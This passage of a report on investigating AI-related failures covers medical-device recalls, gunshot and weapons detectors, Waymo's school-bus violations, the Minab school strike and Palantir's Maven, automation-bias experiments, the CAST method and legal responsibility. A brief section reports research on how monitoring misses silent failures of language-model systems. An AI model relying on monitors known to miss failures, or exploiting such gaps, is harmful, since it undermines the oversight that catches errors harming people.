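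About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared this way. This may partly reflect that many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. Using a method that accounts for the shorter follow-up of newer devices, the researchers estimated that 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in the first year and another 3.1 per cent in the next two years together, so the risk still seems to be highest at the start.

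Devices without a reported clinical test had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. The recall rate was 2.6 per cent for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8 per cent for those without one, and 7.2 per cent where the information was missing. The association was weak after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Missing information was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

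Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone. Problems with how people used a device affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. A count of "AI recalls" therefore includes many failures in which the classifier may have worked correctly.

A recall also requires someone to notice a fault and act on it, so a device may have no recalls because nobody is checking it rather than because it is safe. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products too early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints.

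### Reports of harm

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries from manufacturers, hospitals and others. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined those about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi during the system's first three years or so on the market. The manufacturer added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, and the FDA had received at least 100 more reports by November 2025. The reports, which are unconfirmed, describe injuries to at least ten people. Two who suffered strokes have sued.

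Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Increased use alone would explain this only if surgeons had used the system roughly nine times as often. Use of a new product could grow that much, but the reports don't include the number of operations. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, said the reports show only that a system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

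Testing the suspicion properly would require the number of operations before and after the software change, and recordings from the operations that went wrong. Engineers could use the recordings to compare an instrument's displayed position with its real one under both the old and new software.

*Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a device without AI, notes that the FDA's database cannot be used to calculate adverse event rates, compare two products or establish a cause, and that many of its reports are incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports about AI devices and found extensive gaps in important fields. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes research on medical devices of all kinds that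 found late and inaccurate reporting had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter, which many American police forces have bought, uses microphones in the street to locate gunfire. Software classifies each loud sound, and employees of its maker, SoundThinking, listen to the recording before they alert the police. An audit of the alerts therefore measures the software and the reviewers together.

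Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those, or 10.9 per cent. The New York City Comptroller's audit of June 2024 found a similar result. In June 2023, for instance, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not confirm the other 771.

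SoundThinking claims 97 per cent accuracy. It replies to such audits that the police often find nothing after real gunfire, because the shooter has left and there may be no cartridge cases or witnesses. This is a fair objection to treating every unconfirmed alert as a false alarm. But the company's own figure counts unconfirmed alerts as correct unless the police report an error, and officers who find an empty street have little reason to report one.

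The New York records are compatible with both positions. Between 13 and 95 per cent of the alerts were correct, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed ones were gunfire. More alerts of the same kind would not narrow this range. Independent experts might narrow it by listening to a random sample of the recordings without knowing what the police had found, although they could still mistake some fireworks for shots.

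The audits do measure how often an alert leads officers to evidence of a crime. A city deciding whether to pay for the system may care more about this than about the classifier's accuracy.

### Weapons scanners

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations. The scanners use sensors and machine learning to distinguish weapons from everyday metal objects as people walk through. The police department reported that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and led officers to 12 knives and no guns.

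If these were all the alarms, about 9 per cent were correct, and the scanners wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of the people without weapons. The police searched people the scanners had flagged, so they did not learn how many weapons the scanners had missed. The police found no guns, which could mean that nobody carried one past the scanners or that the scanners failed to detect them. To measure sensitivity, testers would have to carry weapons through the scanners.

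In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners, including that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. Its complaint described a 2022 incident in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner into a school and used it to stab another student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreed not to make unsupported claims, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said that the case concerned its past marketing and did not challenge the technology's effectiveness. The FTC was examining whether Evolv had evidence for its advertising, so the settlement does not include an error rate.

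### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a crisp packet, which Omnilert's gun detector had flagged in images from a school camera. According to the school district, several separate steps led to the police arriving.

| Step | What happened |
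|---|---|
| Classifier's output | The software flagged the packet as a possible gun |
| Human review | The district's safety staff looked at the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it |
| Decision to call police | The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for support |

The first step produced a false positive, as any detector watching thousands of students sometimes will, and the second step corrected it. If the cancellation had reached the principal, the police would presumably not have come, so a communication failure turned a routine error into an armed response. Omnilert said that its process had functioned as intended. This is defensible for a product that passes doubtful images to people, but a school buys the whole system, including how people learn that an alert is over.

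The incident can't show whether Omnilert's detector raises too many false alarms. To find that out, an auditor would need every alert over a period and the reviewers' decisions. The auditor would also need tests with real or imitation guns to estimate how many the detector misses.

### Waymo and school buses

In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month. Evidence of a pattern rather than a rare lapse came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally.

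In November 2025 the district told Waymo that the cameras had recorded 19 violations by its cars since the school year began. At least five happened after the company told the district about changes to its software. The following month Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, although it had already installed the new version. The cameras recorded further violations into January 2026, when the NTSB also began to investigate.

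The cameras were useful because they did not depend on Waymo. If a car's software fails to recognise a stopped bus, or wrongly permits the car to pass it, the car may record the manoeuvre as an ordinary one, and a search of Waymo's logs for errors might never find it. The cameras also let the district check whether the new software had worked. They could not show why the cars drove on, and the district's figures don't include how many times Waymo's cars stopped correctly.

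The recall does not appear to have solved the problem, since most of the incidents known to NHTSA came after Waymo had reported the fix complete. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because schools close for much of the summer and the number of citations depends on how many buses have cameras and who reviews the recordings. A more convincing test would compare violations per stopped bus encountered before and after each software change. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has yet published a finding on the cause.

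### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from many industries. The largest public collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely mainly on press reports and volunteers. They show what kinds of failure have occurred, but not how common each kind is, because nobody records how often the same systems worked, and the press is much more likely to report a frightening mistake at a school than a missed diagnosis. An increase in recorded incidents could also come from wider use of AI or greater interest among journalists.

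The causes listed in these databases are often guesses by outsiders. Even for the well-studied Epic model, Santoro and the Michigan researchers disagree about whether the records or the model's design was to blame. A volunteer with only two newspaper articles about a crash is much less able to determine the cause.

Researchers use language models to sort the reports because there are so many of them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of ten incidents, rated their severity and classified their causes and risks. The two then agreed on joint answers, and the researchers compared the answers of eight language models with these.

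The human reviewers often disagreed before their discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity and cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level in every category.

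The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they then tested the model, so the model may do less well on new ones. They plan a larger study. The people also agreed with each other only moderately, so matching them is a low standard. And since the people and the models read the same press reports, they can agree on a cause that the reporters got wrong.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined how often monitoring misses the failures it should catch. Of 36 public incidents, most of which involved language models, she classified 19 (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

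Five of the 19 belong to a category that Bajaj defines as failures of the monitoring itself, which are silent by definition. Without this category, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45 per cent. Bajaj did all the labelling herself. A second person later classified 20 incidents by type of failure and agreed with her every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI. The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, although 14 of them are composites that she constructed.

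Bajaj took the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and news reports, so each was serious enough for someone to write about. The 53 per cent figure therefore cannot be generalised to all failures. If a sepsis model misses a patient who then dies, the hospital may record only a death from infection. The case will not enter any incident database unless someone later compares the model's scores with the patient's records.

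## Interviews, reviews and the people around the system

A log can record that a sepsis alert appeared on a nurse's screen, but not whether she saw it, doubted it or was busy with another patient. Investigators have to ask her, and they can compare her answer with the staffing rota, her training and any earlier complaints about false alarms. In the Gettysburg case, the ship's equipment alone could not have shown that the people on watch were unaware of the IFF failure.

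Interviews matter even more when the machine data are secret. The Pentagon has published no software records from the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, so most of what outsiders know about AI's role in it comes from people who spoke to reporters.

### The official record on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of it. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. A stray missile therefore seems unlikely, and the main question is why the school was on the target list.

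US officials have said little about this on the record. On 13 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which had carried out the strike, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he wasn't certain who was responsible, KTNV reported. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

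The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The department, however, said the investigation was still going on. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

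A United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September, has published the fullest findings of any official body. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school, and no evidence that anyone had used the building for military purposes, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also reached legal conclusions about responsibility. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission had no help from the US government, which did not answer its three letters.

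The mission concluded that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas US officials have told reporters about an old record that listed the site as a military facility. Both accounts could be true, but an investigator would look for a recent report about the commander to check the first and a neglected entry about the building to check the second.

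The number of dead is also uncertain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told The New York Times at least 175 people had died, and it was able to match some of the published names with details on body bags and caskets. Santoro's article gives 165, as do early press reports such as WYSU (2026). Shalev writes that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. These last two counts nearly agree, which is some reason to prefer them, but the US government has not confirmed any figure.

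### What officials told reporters

The most detailed account of the cause is Bloomberg's September investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that many small decisions led to the strike, and that several of those decisions had offered a chance to prevent it.

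US military databases still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. Before the war, planners loaded the uncorrected entry into Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs to help the military plan and command operations. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

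Other reports suggest why nobody corrected the entry. According to The New York Times (2026), Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was more concerned with Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) mentions several further reviews of the site after 2019, none of which led to an update. The letter repeats press reports, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

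The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from early 2019 ought to have shown the walls and the playground. The images may have been older or too coarse, or perhaps nobody looked at them closely. An investigator would need the original target file to find out.

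### A missing warning or an ignored one

Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is not clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the data, and that users of such software often come to expect more from it than the contract specifies.

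Palantir's reply may be correct about the contract, but it doesn't explain what the users believed. Investigators would have to look at training materials and what the screens displayed. If Maven showed a ten-year-old entry the same way as one from last week, users could easily have assumed that someone or something had checked both.

CNN's account differs from Bloomberg's in that its sources said the Pentagon's own target-development software did contain alerts about records that needed checking, and that senior commanders set these aside for "expediency". The old intelligence came from two databases, MIDB and its AI-based successor MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

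Both accounts can be true if the alerts appeared in a different program and the people working in Maven never saw them, but the remedies differ. If the targeting staff saw no warning, engineers could make Maven display it. That might have made no difference, though, if commanders had already seen the warning and overridden it.

The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 600 of 1,000 target records carried an alert about their age, and that three of those 600 sites had become civilian. Only 0.5 per cent of the alerts would then mark a site that nobody should strike. That would help explain why commanders in a hurry skipped the checks, though it would not excuse doing so, given the harm a mistake could do. An investigator therefore needs to know how many other records carried the same alert.

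A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If this is true, Maven probably could not do this reliably in February, even if its users expected it to.

### Time and staff

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners had added hundreds of new locations to the target lists in the weeks before, and each came with intelligence to review. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders traditionally review targets too, so the shorter preparation time doesn't show that anyone approved the school within minutes.

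The Pentagon also had far fewer people whose job was to look for civilians near a target. Hegseth had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and had reduced CENTCOM's team from ten to one. When he polled top commanders about the cuts in 2025, all of them wanted to keep the civilian protection programme intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

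For example, if a team has 20 ten-hour days to check 1,000 targets, cutting it from ten people to one reduces the time for each target from two hours of work to 12 minutes.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning, so even a full team might not have seen the file. They were unsure whether a review would have raised questions. A reviewer who relied on the same database as everyone else would have found nothing wrong, but one who searched for the place by name or location seems fairly likely to have raised questions, because the school had a website and years of online activity (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

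Staffing records can show that a check did not happen, but not what it would have found. To estimate that, investigators could give experienced reviewers a set of old target files, a few containing a similar undetected change, and count how many of the changed files they question in 12 minutes and in two hours.

### Whether any classifier failed

In March, before most of these details were known, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists had made the mistake. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that a fixed site like the compound would have come from a list compiled over decades, and that people would have looked at it again in the last day or two. They would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images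 only if they noticed an anomaly. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

The officials Bloomberg cites agree with Albergotti about where the error began. But human error does not rule out a role for AI, since a person can enter a wrong category in a database and others can then miss it because they trust software to find such mistakes. Albergotti also claims that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, which is speculative. Software that compares images might well have detected a new wall, but someone would have had to run it on this site and act on the result.

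To decide whether a classifier failed, an investigator would need to know which models, if any, processed the site and what they produced.

| What may have happened | Evidence that would show it | Did a classifier fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven passed on the database category, and no model checked it | A processing log with no model output for the site's category | No |
| A model examined recent images and missed the school | The images, model version, labels and scores | Yes |
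| A model flagged the site, but nobody acted on the flag | The flag, and a record of who opened it | No |
| Maven ranked the site highly because of the false category | A replay of the ranking with the category corrected | Probably not |

The public evidence fits the first and last rows best. Nobody has published evidence that a learned classifier labelled the school as a military building, and the false category seems to have come from a record that people maintained. The New York Times reported in March that the Pentagon's investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, but their conclusion is not public.

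The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in war, have reported on a 2019 strike in Syria that followed a detection by a Maven classifier. Nobody has shown the same for Minab. The sequence of events in Syria doesn't establish that the detection was wrong or that the people who approved the strike relied on it. An investigator would need the original image, the label and its score, and whatever else the analysts saw before deciding.

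### Experiments on automation bias

If CENTCOM's staff relied on Maven to catch errors, that would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Interviews are weak evidence of automation bias because people are often poor judges of why they trusted something. Researchers can instead run an experiment in which they deliberately put errors in the machine's output and count how many people notice.

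In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
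| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) also measured how well clinicians did without AI. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. When the biased model's predictions came with heat maps that should have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.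 Hospitals therefore can't assume that explanations will protect their staff from bad predictions.

A driving experiment is closer to what reportedly happened at CENTCOM because it concerned what people expected a system to do. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to either a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking straight at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Telling people about a system's limits may therefore not be enough if it has always worked well for them.

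The closest military example is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI slightly tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result may not apply to trained officers dealing with real targets.

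People can also rely too little on a model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists predictions from a model that was more accurate than most of them. Their diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Frequent false alarms do not always teach people to ignore a system, however. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers in the centres with more false alerts neglected the real ones.

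An investigator therefore can't assume automation bias just because a person agreed with a machine that was wrong. The person may have checked the output and made the same mistake independently. Past decisions are better evidence. If CENTCOM's staff had rejected one in 20 of Maven's recommendations during earlier exercises but almost none in February, this would suggest they had stopped checking, though better recommendations could produce the same numbers. The Tempe operator's gaze data are also useful because they show what she did throughout the drive, not only what she later said about it.

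### Hindsight, interests and unnamed sources

Everyone who reviews an accident knows how it ended, and this knowledge can make the outcome seem to have been more likely than it did beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in nineteenth-century Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent, even though he had asked them to judge only from the events before the outcome.

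Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge other people's work. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review real cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

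The Minab evidence may be distorted in the same way. "It was obviously old info," one of CNN's sources said months after the strike. That may well have been obvious, but the planners had many other files in front of them, and many of those were probably old too. The analyst's 2019 note is more convincing because the analyst wrote it years before the strike. Investigators should generally use dated records to establish what people knew, and interviews to find out how they understood it.

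Witnesses also have interests. Commanders may want to blame the database, intelligence analysts may want to blame commanders, and Palantir has a product to sell. People who opposed the cuts to the civilian-harm teams have a reason to emphasise the cuts. These interests are a reason to look for records that would contradict a witness's statement, though they don't make the statement false.

An organisation that investigates itself has the same difficulty. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, an Army investigation concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent loss of life, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. But witnesses told CBS that the buildings were not fortified against such drones, and soldiers said they had seen intelligence before the war that the post was on an Iranian target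 list.

Almost all the sources in the Minab reports are anonymous, so readers can't assess their interests or tell whether Bloomberg and CNN spoke to any of the same people. Many later articles repeat one of these two investigations, so a claim that appears in ten of them may come from only two or three people.

Even people with direct knowledge have contradicted each other. Cohen reported for CNN in July (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that the military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the intelligence on a strike. Three sources considered this a serious omission and said that CENTCOM had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The order setting up the investigation would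 presumably show whether that was the plan from the start. But if the sources are right about the interviews, most people in the military who could check the findings, or learn from them during the war, have not seen them.

### Organising the evidence with CAST

An investigation like this one produces dozens of contributing factors, and a list doesn't show how they connect. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a loss of control over a hazard. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which can be people, organisations or software. Each controller gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback from it, and acts on a model of what is going on. If the feedback is missing or wrong, a controller can do something dangerous that seems reasonable at the time.

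The analyst first collects the basic facts and identifies the hazard, then draws the hierarchy that was supposed to control it. For each controller in it, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had. The analyst then looks for problems that affect the whole hierarchy, such as poor communication or gradual changes over the years, and recommends improvements. Leveson advises against phrases such as "the operator failed to", because they assign blame before anyone has explained the behaviour.

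For Minab, the third step might look like this, with the proviso that most of the entries rest on unnamed sources.

| Controller | Responsibility | Reported action | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Keep target records current | One noted the change in a separate system | The system had no link to the targeting database |
| Targeting staff | Verify each target | Used the outdated category | They expected Maven to flag stale intelligence |
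| Senior commanders | Approve only valid targets | Set aside alerts about old records | They were in a hurry to have targets ready |
| Civilian-harm team | Look for civilians near targets | Did not review the site | It had one member, and planners did not involve it |
| Palantir | Supply and maintain Maven | Did not check the underlying intelligence | It did not consider this its responsibility |

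In several rows of the table, someone had or could have obtained information that did not reach the people who needed it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Kenwood High School, where the principal did not know that safety staff had cancelled the gun alert.

CAST doesn't weigh the quality of the evidence, so an analyst can record a rumour in the same way as a dated log entry. It also doesn't rank the factors, and an analyst can keep extending the hierarchy upwards to Congress or the voters. Applying the but-for test from the Cruise investigation to each row would help, at least where the counterfactual is clear. Correcting the database entry would very probably have taken the school off the target list, but it's much less certain what one more civilian-harm adviser would have changed.

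CAST also cannot explain by itself why this site was hit and others were not. Hurry, staff cuts and reliance on Maven affected all of the more than 1,000 targets on the first day, so they cannot explain what set the school apart. The false entry was specific to the site, unless many other entries were wrong too. To find out whether they were, the Pentagon would have to check the other targets against current images and count how many of their records were out of date.

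## Who answers for an automated error

A full account of an accident doesn't settle who should answer for it. Analysts, targeting staff, commanders and a software company all reportedly had some part in the Minab strike, and each can blame the others. People can help cause harm without deserving blame, and a company can owe compensation even if it did nothing wrong. Some philosophers argue that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

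### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its programmers nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. The machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

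*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, or to blame the commander, who sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow also holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers it wrong to use such weapons.

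Critics mostly reject the claim that no one is to blame when a system behaves unpredictably. A developer may not know which pedestrian a car will fail to detect, but can still know that it will miss some, and so can answer for the decision to release it. Similarly, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that a commander who decides whether to send an autonomous weapon has control over the outcome, even without controlling each step. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap appears only if people fail to set up practices for assigning responsibility, so the technology doesn't make one inevitable.

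The critics seem to have the better argument about the classifiers that investigators have examined most closely. Matthias wrote about machines that go on learning, whereas most of these classifiers have frozen parameters, and their developers can measure how often they fail before anyone relies on them. A harder case is a company that tests its system carefully, describes its limits honestly, and sells a car that kills fewer people than human drivers do. When that car kills someone, perhaps nobody has done wrong, just as when a well-made medicine causes a rare side effect. In both cases, the law can require someone to pay for the harm even if nobody was at fault.

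Minab looks more like what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Even without learned software, so many people can contribute to an organisation's decision that each person's share seems too small to blame them for.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will disappear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation at short notice.

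The Tempe case fits this description in some respects. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case wrote that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but did not explain why. She also advised the police to get an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

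In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, so the plea established that she took such a risk but not that her inattention killed the pedestrian. Uber settled with relatives of the victim within weeks of the crash, so no court examined how much its software or management had contributed.

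Elish's idea fits less well on the question of control. Vasquez had a brake pedal and her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had designed the job, and some months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Vasquez arguably deserved some blame, but she was the only party prosecuted.

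One reason prosecutors charge the operator rather than the company is that crimes usually require proof of a particular person's state of mind. Arizona generally allows a felony charge against a company only if directors or senior managers committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. It is much easier to show that one operator looked at a phone than that a manager knowingly tolerated phone use. Prosecutors in California charged only the driver after a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in 2019, ran a red light and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

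Britain has addressed this problem in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car will generally commit no offence because of how the car drives itself. That person must still respond to a valid request to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company must answer to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. The immunity would not have covered Vasquez, because a test car that needs constant supervision doesn't qualify.

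### Cruise's penalties

The authorities punished Cruise for what it left out of its reports, not for how its car drove. After the San Francisco crash, the company's written reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information about the crash |
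| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with at least two years of extra oversight | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to a federal investigation |

Cruise's penalties add up to about $2.1 million. In the federal criminal case, Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company meets certain conditions. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement, several times the total penalties.

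Regulators had a practical reason to proceed this way, since an incomplete report was easier to prove than a defective car. They only had to compare the report with the video, whereas proving a defect would have meant arguing about reaction times and the mistaken side-impact classification. Such penalties also protect later investigations, since NHTSA depends on companies for most of what it knows about a driverless car's crash.

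The case also shows why internal reviews should be read with caution. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Ten months later, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The law firm may have judged the evidence fairly by its own standard, but anyone who read only its report would have had a more favorable view of the company.

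### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

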